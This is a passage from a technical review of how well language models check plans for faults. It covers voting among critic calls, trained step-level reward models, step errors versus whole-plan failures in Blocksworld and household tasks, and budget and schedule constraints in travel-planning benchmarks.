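The faults the critic can find this way also depend on what it writes down. Bohnet and colleagues' tasks test only preconditions and goals, so the critic only has to track the facts that the actions change. To catch a budget breach or a missed deadline, it would need to add total spending or elapsed time to the state. The experiments do not test whether Gemini would include either of these or update them correctly.

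### When voting helps

Bohnet and colleagues also ran the critic five times on each plan and took the majority verdict. On 3–5 blocks this raised the share of problems solved from 85.5% to 89.3%, close to the perfect checker's 91.5%. Mystery Blocksworld went from 35.2% to 37.8%. (That is slightly above the 37.3% for the perfect checker, but the difference is well within the margin of error.)

Voting works when the checks slip independently. If each check accepts an invalid plan with probability a, the chance that at least three out of five accept it is

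10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

For a = 0.2 this is 5.8%. A smaller panel can also be strict. In the ablation, a critic with two votes did as well as one with five (84.5% and 84.6% of problems solved, against 79.7% for a single check with the same prompt). A tie counted as "wrong", so the two-vote critic accepted a plan only if both checks did. Suppose a single check accepts 20% of invalid plans and rejects 5% of valid ones, with independent errors:

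| Rule | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Two checks, both must accept | 4% | 9.8% |

The strict rule doubles the false rejections, but inside a loop these usually lead only to another attempt, whereas a false acceptance ends the loop with a bad plan. The call counts are consistent with this. If each plan and each vote took one call, the two-vote loop went through about 4.1 plans per problem and the five-vote loop about 2.3. False rejections would matter more to someone who has a single plan and no writer to replace it.

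Voting cannot remove a mistake that every check makes. Suppose again that a critic accepts 20% of invalid plans, but that 15 of those 20 percentage points come from plans that every check misreads in the same way. A majority vote over five checks then still accepts about 15% of invalid plans. One of the Mystery Blocksworld checks contains a misreading that voting would not correct if something in the prompt reliably caused it. The plan begins with the action "feast", which stands for unstacking, but the critic reads it as "overcome", which stands for stacking. The verdict was still right, because the plan was invalid for another reason.

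*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), on panels of language-model judges, uses a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Five judges count as five independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, as 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5, and as one if they always err together. Repeated calls to one model with the same prompt differ only by chance variation in the output, so φ may well be high.

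A majority vote also fails when most checks miss the fault, even if their errors are independent. If each check finds a given fault 30% of the time, a majority of five finds it only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five finds it 83% of the time. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed this pattern in checks of mathematical proofs, where majority voting barely changed the results but rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error improved them steadily.

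Their most effective version combines this rule with closer reading, checking the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stopping at the first error. On 1,000 graded proofs, their scores imply that the detection rate of GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, rose from about 66% to 82%. False rejections rose from 8% to 15%. For stronger models, many of the apparent false rejections were justified because the human graders had missed a real error. For a small open model, 18 of the 20 such rejections that Huang and colleagues reviewed were nonsense. The strict rule therefore suits a checker whose objections are usually sound. The size of the gain may not carry over to plans, because these results are for proofs.

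### Training a critic to judge steps

Critics can also be trained, rather than just prompted, to check each action, as Pisano and Navigli (2026) do in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and people or other language models normally have to label the steps used to train it. In planning, a program can label them. Pisano and Navigli generated about a million steps in eleven PDDL domains and graded each from 0, for an impossible action, to 1, for an action on an optimal plan. Dead ends and detours received grades in between.

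They then added this material to the training of a reward model with seven billion parameters, built for mathematics, and kept one domain, Rooms, out of the training data:

| Test set | Model | Finds the first faulty step | Passes a faultless sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains seen in training | Before | 32.5% | 68.2% |
| Domains seen in training | After | 99.1% | 86.0% |
| Rooms, unseen | Before | 9.5% | 100% |
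| Rooms, unseen | After | 83.1% | 98.9% |

The result in Rooms is the more useful one because it suggests that a small model can learn something general about checking actions. A critic that worked only in domains with a planner and a million labelled steps would have little use. A step can get a low grade for being wasteful even when it is legal, so the figures are not quite detection rates for invalid plans. The test sequences also use template sentences, and Pisano and Navigli left out very long plans.

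Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, use checking to train a model that writes plans. The model learns from plans with explained faults, then produces chains of state, action and next state, and VAL checks each transition. They report planning accuracy of up to 94%. This figure covers only plans the model writes itself, so it doesn't measure how often the model would accept someone else's invalid plan.

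Models may need separate training to check plans. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) points out that practice on correct plans teaches a model which steps to take but doesn't explicitly teach it to recognise invalid ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on valid plans, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations. The classifier could separate valid from invalid next actions even for some models whose output probabilities did this badly. A model may therefore encode the information that a step is impossible but not use it in its answer.

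Reading the writer's reasoning does not always help a critic either. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares models that judge only their final answer with models that also read the reasoning behind it. Reading the reasoning helps on some tasks, but on tasks with detailed instructions it causes false acceptances, because the critic approves the correct plan in the reasoning and misses that the output departs from it. Bohnet and colleagues' critic avoids this error because it is given the problem and the plan but not the writer's reasoning.

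Whether a model needs to write out the state depends partly on the domain. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that judge a plan without writing anything before the verdict. The paper proves that a transformer trained on short plans can learn to check longer ones in "well-formed" domains such as Blocksworld, where every effect listed for an action actually changes something. In these domains, a fact alternates between true and false, so the network can work out its current value by counting the actions that switched it on and off.

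The count fails if an action may change nothing, such as adding red to a bag that already contains red. The checker then has to find the last action that affected the fact, and Sarrof and colleagues show that such networks should not learn to generalise in some domains of this kind. In their experiments, small networks trained on plans of up to 100 actions stayed accurate on plans of up to 200 in well-formed domains. Accuracy fell with length in the version of the bag domain that allows redundant actions. It was no better than chance in a light-switching puzzle where the effect of each press depends on the current state, although rewriting the puzzle in well-formed terms solved the problem. A critic that wrote down the state would not need to count or search, provided that it copied and updated the state correctly.

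## Step errors and whole-plan failures in formal planning tests

In the 2023 tests of GPT-4, which include one of the few direct comparisons of step errors and whole-plan failures, the critic seemed to catch missed goals more often than impossible actions. The opposite would be natural to expect, since a critic that reads line by line will come to a bad step, but no single line contains a missed goal or a broken ordering rule.

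### GPT-4's verdicts by kind of plan

Stechly and colleagues tabulate GPT-4's verdicts on their prepared plans by whether the plan was correct, contained a step error or failed to reach the goal.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans called invalid | 22% | 97% |
| Step errors called invalid | 70% | 100% |
| Goal failures called invalid | 98% | 98% |
| Step errors, minus false alarms | 48 points | 3 points |
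| Goal failures, minus false alarms | 76 points | 1 point |

The last two rows subtract the share of correct plans that GPT-4 rejected. A critic that rejected 22% of all plans at random would reject 22% of the faulty plans too, so only the excess shows that it responds to faults. In Blocksworld, the excess is 48 points for step errors and 76 for goal failures. With 100 plans of each kind, chance could move this 28-point gap by about nine points either way, which is too little to close it. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, and the excess of 3 points for step errors and 1 point for goal failures is no evidence that it noticed either kind of fault.

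GPT-4's checks of its own Blocksworld plans do not show whether it detects impossible actions more reliably than missed goals. It rejected 25 of the 40 plans that contained an impossible action (62.5%) and 3 of the 5 that missed the goal (60%). With only five plans, the true rate for missed goals could be anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

There is also reason to doubt the 98% for Blocksworld. The paper's breakdowns for Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld have identical entries for goal failures: 98 plans rejected, 12 with the right kind of fault named, and 12 with the exact fault named. This may be a coincidence, but only the Mystery Blocksworld breakdown matches the paper's own totals.

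If the Mystery Blocksworld row was copied into the wrong table and every other row is right, the result depends on which of the paper's totals is correct. The total of 64 false acceptances would imply that GPT-4 rejected 83% of goal failures in Blocksworld. That is 61 points above the false-alarm rate, compared with 48 points for step errors, so goal failures would still be ahead. The accuracy figure of 359 correct verdicts out of 500 would imply that GPT-4 rejected only 30% of goal failures, which is 8 points above the false-alarm rate, and the order would reverse. We cannot tell from the published figures which total is right, so they make the usual expectation doubtful without establishing the opposite.

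### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Besides its verdict, GPT-4 had to report the exact fault, either the first impossible action with its unmet preconditions or the unmet goals.

| Plans | Number | Called invalid | Right kind of fault | Exact fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, step errors | 100 | 70 | 63 | 8 |
| Blocksworld, goal failures | 100 | 98 | 12 | 12 |
| Blocksworld, random actions | 100 | 100 | 94 | 2 |
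| Blocksworld, GPT-4's own step errors | 40 | 25 | 24 | 0 |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4's own goal failures | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mystery, step errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |
| Mystery, goal failures | 100 | 98 | 12 | 12 |
| Mystery, random actions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| Mystery, GPT-4's own step errors | 89 | 89 | 89 | 12 |
| Mystery, GPT-4's own goal failures | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 named the exact fault in 8% of the prepared step errors, 12% of the goal failures, and none of its own plans that contained an impossible action. Most of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong explanation. The large gap in correct rejections between the two kinds of fault nearly disappears when the explanation must also be right.

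GPT-4's higher score for naming the right kind of fault in step errors (63%, against 12% for goal failures) may not support the usual expectation, because GPT-4 seems to have blamed an impossible action almost by default. The prompt offered only two kinds of reason, and GPT-4 did not give the right one for 86 of the 98 goal failures it rejected. Unless it ignored the format, it was reporting an impossible action in plans that had none. A critic that always gave that reason would also score well on step errors, because the reason would be right whenever a plan did contain an impossible action.

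The same habit could explain why exact answers are more common in Mystery Blocksworld than in Blocksworld. The first action in a random sequence is often impossible, so a critic that objects to every action from the first onward will often name the right one. The 59% in Mystery Blocksworld is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4 followed the plan.

One critique printed in the paper shows how these explanations go wrong. GPT-4's output states that, after the blue block is placed on the red block, the arm cannot lift the yellow block because the blue block is on top of it. The critique has the form of a precondition check, but it describes an impossible state, since the blue block cannot be on both blocks at once.

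An accurate explanation of what is wrong with a plan can greatly help a model repair it, but only if the model can use the explanation. In the Blocksworld loop with VAL as the critic, GPT-4 solved 60 of 100 problems when it was told only that a plan was wrong, and 87 when it was also told the first error. In Mystery Blocksworld, the extra detail made no useful difference (10 solved without it and 8 with it).

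### Why a precondition can be harder to check than the goal

If GPT-4 did reject goal failures more readily, the structure of Blocksworld may explain why. A critic must know the exact state at that point in the plan to check a precondition, but can often notice a missed goal without knowing the exact state.

In the earlier example, the goal is to have orange on red. Orange is not on red at the start, and only the action "stack orange on red" can put it there. The plan that misses the goal lacks this action, so a critic can detect the failure by comparing the goal with the list of actions, without working out any states. The plan with the step error includes the action, so it passes this rough check. A critic can find its error only if it tracks that yellow now covers red.

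Checking a plan's steps also takes more tests than checking its goal. In a Blocksworld plan that runs, the arm alternates between taking a block and releasing one. Taking a block has three preconditions, and releasing it has one or two. A ten-action plan therefore requires 20 to 25 precondition tests, spread over ten different states. The goal usually requires testing only a few facts in one state.

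The rough check can fail, for instance when a later action takes orange off red again. It would also have trouble with a plan that meets most of the goal but misses one detail. How easy goal failures are to spot depends on how a test's designers make them. A plan that stops halfway is easier to recognize as a failure than one that builds the whole tower with two blocks swapped. A high detection rate on one set of goal failures may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

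It is also unclear whether GPT-4 used anything like this check. If it had detected the missing line, it could have named the unmet goal, but it did so for only 12 of the 100 plans. This is possibly because the prompt asked for the verdict before the reasons. GPT-4 could have reached the right verdict from a rough mismatch between the plan and the goal, then added its standard claim that an action was impossible. The experiment does not test this explanation.

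### Household plans

Later work on household robots is often closer to the usual expectation, but it measures something different. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses language models to correct plans for everyday tasks such as cooking and cleaning. The method translates the task into Linear Temporal Logic, a notation for stating what must happen at some point, always, or until something else happens. A language model then goes through the plan with a sliding window, which shows it the current action and a few before and after. It can keep, remove or move the action, or add a missing step.

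Grigorev and colleagues compared this with three simpler checks, all run on the small model Llama 3.2 1B. They scored each corrected plan by its distance from a reference plan, and these are the average numbers of faults per plan:

| Check | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Neighbouring pairs of actions | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Chain of thought | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
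| Sliding window | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM with Llama | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| VerifyLLM with Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

The simple sliding-window check raised order errors from 16.48 to 22.84, as we would expect if a critic that sees only part of the plan makes local changes that damage the whole. But the window alone can't be the cause, because VerifyLLM also uses one and reduced order errors, slightly with Llama and by a lot with Claude.

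Part of the increase also comes from the way the paper counts order errors. It counts one for each position where the plan and the reference differ, plus one for each action by which the plan is longer. If the reference is A, B, C, D and a critic inserts X at the front, the plan scores five order errors, although A to D are still in the right order. The window check added more than four actions per plan on average, so its bad score may reflect needless insertions more than misplaced steps.

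The logic formulas contributed little. Removing them raised the order errors of the version with Claude only from 9.47 to 9.80. The paper's tea-making example suggests why. Its formula requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve at some point, but in any order, so a plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it. Formulas of this kind can reveal a missing action but not a misplaced one, so the language model had to handle most order errors.

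The method's F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reports that are correct, rose from 0.58 with a window of three actions to 0.65 with five, then fell to 0.54 with seven. Grigorev and colleagues think the largest window brings in irrelevant detail. These results are weak evidence of what critics detect, because they describe plans after repair. A critic that spots a fault but repairs it badly looks the same as one that never noticed it. A workable plan that differs from the reference also counts as faulty.

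In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) directly measured how well four models detect faulty steps. They marked by hand the redundant, contradictory and missing actions in 100 recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, then asked the models to find them. In a single pass, the models found between 68% (DeepSeek-R1) and 80% (o4-mini) of the faults, and between 85% and 100% of the actions they flagged were faulty. A simple rule-based program found 22% of the faults.

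The paper pools the three kinds of fault, so it gives no separate rate for faults of the whole plan. Redundant actions also do not make a plan invalid in the sense used here, since the plan may still reach its goal. The models tended to overlook waste when someone picked up an object early and used it much later. They also wrongly objected to necessary preparation and to picking up a plate a second time for another purpose. In these cases the reason for or against an action lies elsewhere in the sequence, which suggests that critics have trouble when related actions are far apart, whatever the kind of fault.

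### When every step is sound and the answer is wrong

The strongest support for the usual expectation comes from question answering. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) tested three models on questions that require several facts, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Each model received all the evidence it needed and answered 866 questions with written reasoning, for a total of 2,598 responses.

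Human annotators judged whether each response was locally sound and whether it was globally sufficient. A response is locally sound if the evidence and earlier steps support each step. It is globally sufficient if the reasoning addresses the question and establishes the model's final answer. In one locally sound response, a model correctly worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but the response was not globally sufficient because the model then gave the wrong answer, *Please Give*.

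Of the 2,598 responses, 1,914 passed both tests and 539 had at least one unsound step. The other 145 had only sound steps but failed as a whole. Chu and colleagues ran five automatic detectors on all of them, each set so that it flagged at most 5% of the good responses:

| Detector | What it compares | Unsound step: detected | Sound steps, failed whole: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Evidence and whole response | 40.8% | 11.0% |
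| VeriScore | Evidence and whole response | 39.5% | 9.7% |
| AlignScore | Evidence and steps | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Alignment judge | Question and reasoning | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Closure detector | Reasoning and answer | 13.7% | 42.8% |

RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore are existing methods that check whether the evidence supports a response's claims. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of them detects unsound steps at a rate 36 percentage points above chance, but detects whole-plan failures at a rate only 6 points above chance.

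The alignment judge and the closure detector do better on whole-plan failures because they check for them directly. The alignment judge checks whether the reasoning is directed at the right target, and it detects two thirds of the responses that went after something else. The closure detector checks whether the reasoning establishes the submitted answer, and it detects 56.5% of the cases where the reasoning led to the right answer but the model submitted another. Each still misses more than half of the 145 failures.

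RAGAS and the alignment judge both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, but used different questions. The model detected 11.0% of the failures with one question and 42.1% with the other. So a low detection rate may reflect what a critic was asked to check, and a more capable model given the same narrow question would not necessarily do much better.

Another weakness of RAGAS and VeriScore is that they report the fraction of statements that the evidence supports, so a response with five sound steps and a wrong answer still scores high. A plan critic that graded each step and took the average would have the same problem. One impossible action among twenty would hardly lower the average, even though a plan is valid only if it passes every test.

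The two failures of the whole have rough counterparts in plans. A plan can be aimed at something other than the task, or it can end in a state that does not satisfy the goal. Neither failure resembles breaking a budget or an ordering rule, so the study provides little evidence about those constraints. It does support telling a critic that checks each step to also compare the result with the goal, as a separate instruction. Bohnet and colleagues' critic already covers part of this, because it has a verdict for plans that do not reach the goal.

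The relative difficulty of checking steps and wholes is much less likely to carry over from question answering to planning. In question answering, a fact established at step 2, such as a director's birth in 1926, is still true at step 5, so a checker only has to find the support somewhere. In a plan, actions can make earlier facts false. "Red is clear" may be true at step 1 and false at step 3, so a checker also has to make sure that nothing has removed the support since. This makes steps harder to check in a plan than in an argument, and it may explain why the results of Chu and colleagues are the opposite of those for GPT-4 in Blocksworld.

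### Ordering rules and distance

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested rules about the order of events, which neither Blocksworld nor the film questions include. They told language-model agents the rules, then asked other models to find violations in the finished records of what the agents had done. The records came from two text-based games and from Trucks, a delivery domain from the planning competitions, where a typical rule is that package 1 must arrive before package 3. A program with exact information about each step supplied the true answers.

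They compared two ways of dividing the work. In the first, a language model reads the record and the rules in English and reports the violations. In the second, the language model only notes which relevant events happen at each step, such as the delivery of package 1, and a program applies the rule. After each step, the program rewrites the rule to state only what remains to be satisfied. For example, once an invoice arrives, the rule "pay every invoice eventually" creates an obligation to pay it, which the program keeps track of until the invoice is paid, however many steps that takes.

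With the program's help, even small models matched or beat leading models that judged the records alone. In controlled experiments, the language models were markedly less accurate when the events were further apart, when there were more rules, and when more kinds of event were relevant. This is good evidence that whole-plan constraints are hard for model critics, but it doesn't show that they are harder than step errors. A precondition that depends on an action fifty steps earlier might be just as hard to check, and the study didn't compare the two.

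*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on individual steps and on overall order, using the same 6,885 sets of instructions from wikiHow for both tasks. In the first task, the researchers replaced one step with a step from another set of instructions on a similar topic, and the model had to find the replacement. In the second, they shuffled the steps, and the model had to restore the order.

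| Model | Found the replaced step | Restored the order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 16.0% |

Every model was better at finding the single replaced step than at restoring the order of the steps, and on instructions with nine or more steps the highest score for restoring the order was 33.1%. This is weak evidence that the whole is harder than the parts, because restoring an order is a much larger task than noticing that something is out of order. With five steps, a random guess finds the replaced step one time in five and the right order one time in 120. Some instructions also allow more than one sensible order, but the test accepts only one.

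The local task also differs from a precondition test because a model can spot a step from another recipe by seeing that it doesn't fit the topic or goal, without working out what is possible at that point. Every set of instructions in this task contains exactly one replaced step, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. Still, the small gap for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that language models need not do much worse on whole sequences.

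### What a direct comparison would need

A fair test would put an impossible action and a broken rule into separate copies of the same plan. No published test appears to do this, although the components for one exist. *LexiCon* (2025), which tests how well models write plans, includes a program that generates planning problems with a chosen number of temporal constraints and another that checks plans against them. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), on planning for robots, sorts a validator's messages into failed preconditions, unmet goals and broken PDDL3 constraints, so the actual type of fault can be determined automatically.

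*APTBench* (2025) already derives several faulty versions from one correct plan. It prompts a language model to put a step before one it depends on, leave out an essential step, or add a harmful one. These versions share most of their text with the original, which removes many accidental differences. But the language model's changes may not always have the intended effect, and leaving out or adding a step also changes the plan's length. In a formal domain, even the actions can stay the same.

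Suppose a truck has to take packages 1 and 3 from a depot to a shop, and package 1 must arrive first. "Load" and "unload" apply wherever the truck happens to be:

| Version | Actions in order | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Load 1, load 3, drive, unload 1, unload 3 | Nothing |
| Step error | Load 1, drive, load 3, unload 1, unload 3 | Package 3 is still at the depot when the truck tries to load it |
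| Goal failure | Load 1, load 3, unload 3, drive, unload 1 | Package 3 never reaches the shop |
| Broken ordering rule | Load 1, load 3, drive, unload 3, unload 1 | Package 3 arrives before package 1 |

All four versions contain the same five instructions, so a critic can't tell them apart by length or vocabulary. The experimenter can subtract the critic's false-alarm rate, the share of valid plans it rejects, from all three detection rates. The experimenter can also add harmless actions between "drive" and "load 3" in the second version, and between "unload 3" and "unload 1" in the last, until the gap is the same in both. If critics then missed both faults about equally often, distance would more likely explain differences seen elsewhere. If they still missed the broken rule more often, the kind of fault would matter regardless of distance.

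## Budgets, schedules and other constraints that span a plan

Whether an everyday plan works usually depends on its budget and timetable, neither of which features in Blocksworld. Several benchmarks ask language models to plan trips, meetings or shopping from requests in ordinary language, then check the results with code. Their scores measure how well models write plans, not how often they notice a broken constraint in a finished one. Some of the most informative results on the latter involve research proposals rather than itineraries.

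### How programs check an itinerary

Code can check a constraint only if someone has written it as an exact condition. *WorldTravel* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 150 trips in five European cities, states its timing rules this way. In the table, activity i starts at s and finishes at f. The rules on overlaps and hotels come from *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which covers trips for several people.

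| Constraint | What the program tests | What it must read |
|---|---|---|
| Booked entry | sᵢ is one of the available slots | One activity |
| Opening hours | sᵢ to fᵢ lies within the opening hours | One activity |
| Minimum visit | fᵢ − sᵢ ≥ the required time | One activity |
| Travel time | sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + journey time + time to queue on arrival | Two neighbouring activities |
| No overlaps | No two activities of the same person share any time | Neighbours, once sorted by start time |
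| Nights | Every night away has exactly one hotel booking | The whole plan |
| Budget | Sum of price × quantity ≤ the limit | The whole plan |

In one *WorldTravel* example, a Berlin museum admits visitors at 14:00, 16:00 or 17:00 and closes at 18:00. The visit needs at least four hours, so only the 14:00 entry works. If the journey takes 15 minutes and arrival another 15, lunch has to end by 13:30. The planner has to find this slot and fit the morning around it.

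Each of these timing rules involves only one activity or two consecutive activities in the finished plan, so a constraint that makes a plan hard to write doesn't always make it hard to check. Only the budget and nights constraints in the table require the checker to read the whole plan.

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark that many later ones build on, has 13 constraints. Eight are "commonsense" rules, such as a route that returns to the starting city, and five are "hard" constraints, including the budget. According to a prompt printed in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026), the program runs the hard checks only on plans that pass certain earlier ones. A plan with missing entries may therefore never be checked against the budget.

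*Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the same 13 constraints into eight local and five global ones. A constraint is local if it concerns one aspect of the trip, such as meals, and global if it spans several, as a budget does. This division differs from the one between step errors and whole-plan constraints. A rule against eating at the same restaurant twice concerns only meals, but a checker has to read every meal in the plan to apply it.

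Coded checks can also be wrong. In several benchmarks, a language model first converts the itinerary into a form the program can read, and this conversion can introduce errors. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) compares a program's verdicts on 100 model-written trips with a careful manual review. The program was right in 95 cases, and the other five had minor discrepancies, such as a misinterpreted constraint. Errors at that rate would hardly affect the measured performance of a critic that misses a third of all breaches, but they could hide the difference between two very good critics.

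### Why a plan can pass most checks and still fail

If a plan satisfies each of n constraints with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it satisfies all of them is qⁿ. If plans meet each of ten constraints 90% of the time, about 35% of plans are valid. For 90% of plans to be valid, they would have to meet each constraint about 99% of the time.

The result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. When each of the ten constraints is met 90% of the time, 90% of plans are valid if all the failures fall on the same tenth of plans, but none is valid if every plan breaks exactly one constraint.

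In TravelPlanner, the simple formula works well for the eight commonsense rules. Lu and colleagues report both the share of rules that plans satisfied and the share of plans that satisfied all of them. These are the results for models that wrote plans without extra help:

| Model | Rules satisfied | All eight satisfied, predicted | All eight satisfied, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
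| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.7% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 19.3% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 24.8% | 27.8% |

Despite the close match, the failures probably cluster somewhat rather than being independent. The prediction assumes that all eight rules are equally hard. If they are not, independent failures would result in fewer valid plans than the table predicts.

In *WorldTravel* they cluster much more. GPT-5.2, the best of the ten models, broke 21.9% of the hard constraints on average. Each task has at least ten constraints, and more than 15 on average, though this count may include a few that don't affect feasibility. With ten independent hard constraints, 8% of its plans would be feasible. In fact 32.7% were, so many of the breaches must have been concentrated in the worst plans. (People who planned a sample of 30 trips produced feasible plans 78% of the time.)

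Clustering also affects how a critic should be tested. Suppose a critic detects any one breach with probability 0.4, independently of the others. It rejects 40% of the plans with a single breach but 87% of the plans with four, because detecting any one of them is enough. A critic will therefore score higher on a test set of plans with many breaches than on one of nearly correct plans. If better writers leave fewer breaches in each invalid plan, the same critic will miss a larger share of those plans.

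The way a benchmark combines its checks can also hide failures. *Trip+* (2026) scores feasibility by averaging the pass rates of individual checks, so a trip with one impossible transfer can still get a high score. *GroupTravelBench* avoids this by counting a plan as valid only if it passes all nine checks.

### How well models write such plans

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team show in *DEEPPLANNING* that a model can score high on individual constraints even when its plan fails as a whole. They gave models 120 travel tasks in both Chinese and English. The model had to look up trains, hotels, restaurants and sights in a database, then write a timetable to the minute with an itemised budget.

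A program tests each trip plan on 21 points in eight areas, such as opening hours, travel time and the arithmetic of the costs. A plan gets credit for an area only if it passes every point in it. A separate score records whether the plan meets all the traveller's specific requests. A fully correct plan passes all eight areas and meets every request. The table shows results for four of the strongest models on these tasks, averaged over four runs. All four models reason before answering. The last column gives the share of fully correct plans we would expect if failures were independent and all eight areas equally hard.

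| Model | Areas passed | All requests met | Fully correct | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 10% |
| o3 | 76.5% | 55.6% | 11.3% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 passed almost nine in ten areas, but only about a third of its trips were fully correct. This is close to the rate expected if failures in different areas were independent.

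Zhang and colleagues also examined 80 failed trip plans by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 101 failures to fit the parts together, such as overlapping activities or too many restaurants of the same type, and 86 breaches of limits that the traveller had not mentioned, such as booking four people onto a flight with two seats left. The first category was the largest, but it mixes faults that involve the whole trip with faults between neighbouring activities, so we can't tell from the count how many a critic could find locally.

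None of this measures whether models can detect faults. A model that writes an over-budget plan might detect the error when asked to add up the costs, or it might make the same mistake again.

A later test suggests that budgets and timetables are no longer the main obstacle for the models that write the best plans. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only rules to score 15 models on 533 solvable trip-planning tasks. GPT-5.6 wrote a fully correct plan for 46.2% of them, and the median model for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 passed eight of the nine kinds of check at least 86.7% of the time. The ninth covers needs that the traveller implied but didn't state, such as facilities for a disabled traveller, and GPT-5.6 met these in only 46.3% of the tasks where they arose. The two benchmarks use different data and rules, so the difference between 35.0% and 46.2% doesn't measure progress.

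### What self-correction does and does not measure

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, included an early experiment in which models checked plans of this kind. The benchmark supplies flight connections, calendars and travel times, so models do not have to look anything up. Each trip task has only one correct answer. In one, the traveller has 14 days and wants to spend 4 in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. Direct flights link London to the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14.

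The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The stays add up to 16 days, two more than the trip, because each day of travel counts towards both cities. A critic that added the stays correctly but required them to total 14 days would wrongly reject this plan.

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of the trips, GPT-4 31.1%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 25.6%, GPT-3.5 7.3% and GPT-4o 3.7%. When Zheng and colleagues then told models to check their plans and fix any mistakes, accuracy fell in every model they tested this way. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5, though the paper plots the losses by number of cities and doesn't give one figure per model.

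Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be overconfident when they correct themselves. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-3.5 had few correct plans to spoil. Its accuracy was 7.3%, so it could not lose more than 7.3 points.

The drop also doesn't tell us how many faults the models noticed. Let p be the share of plans that are correct at the start, d the detection rate, r the share of detected plans that the model repairs successfully, and b the false rejection rate. With only one correct answer, any change to the itinerary of a correct plan ruins it. If the model revises every plan it rejects, accuracy changes by

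(1 − p)dr − pb

Gemini 1.5 Pro's initial plans were correct 34.8% of the time. If a critic detected 80% of the incorrect plans, repaired 5% of those it detected, and rejected 15% of the correct ones, the repairs would add 2.6 percentage points to accuracy and the false rejections would remove 5.2, for a net loss of 2.6 points. The experiment therefore shows that the models spoiled more correct plans than they repaired incorrect ones, but it doesn't show that they were bad at finding faults.

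The result also comes from older models and a loosely specified check. Gemini 1.5 Pro did improve its own Blocksworld plans with DeepMind's later action-by-action instruction.

### How model judges compare with code and people

Travel benchmarks could support a more direct test, because their programs already check each constraint separately. A critic's single verdict on a whole plan wouldn't show which constraints it missed. For instance, in the fitness-planning task from *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a model acting as verifier judges whether a plan meets all its constraints together. If it wrongly accepts a plan, the verdict doesn't show whether it missed the limit on total training time or the lack of a machine.

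Li and colleagues' main positive finding is that the models were much better at comparing partial plans than at writing correct ones. Such comparisons can help a search, but they do not show that a plan is valid. For example, if two trips both exceed the budget, the cheaper one may rightly rank first even though neither is valid.

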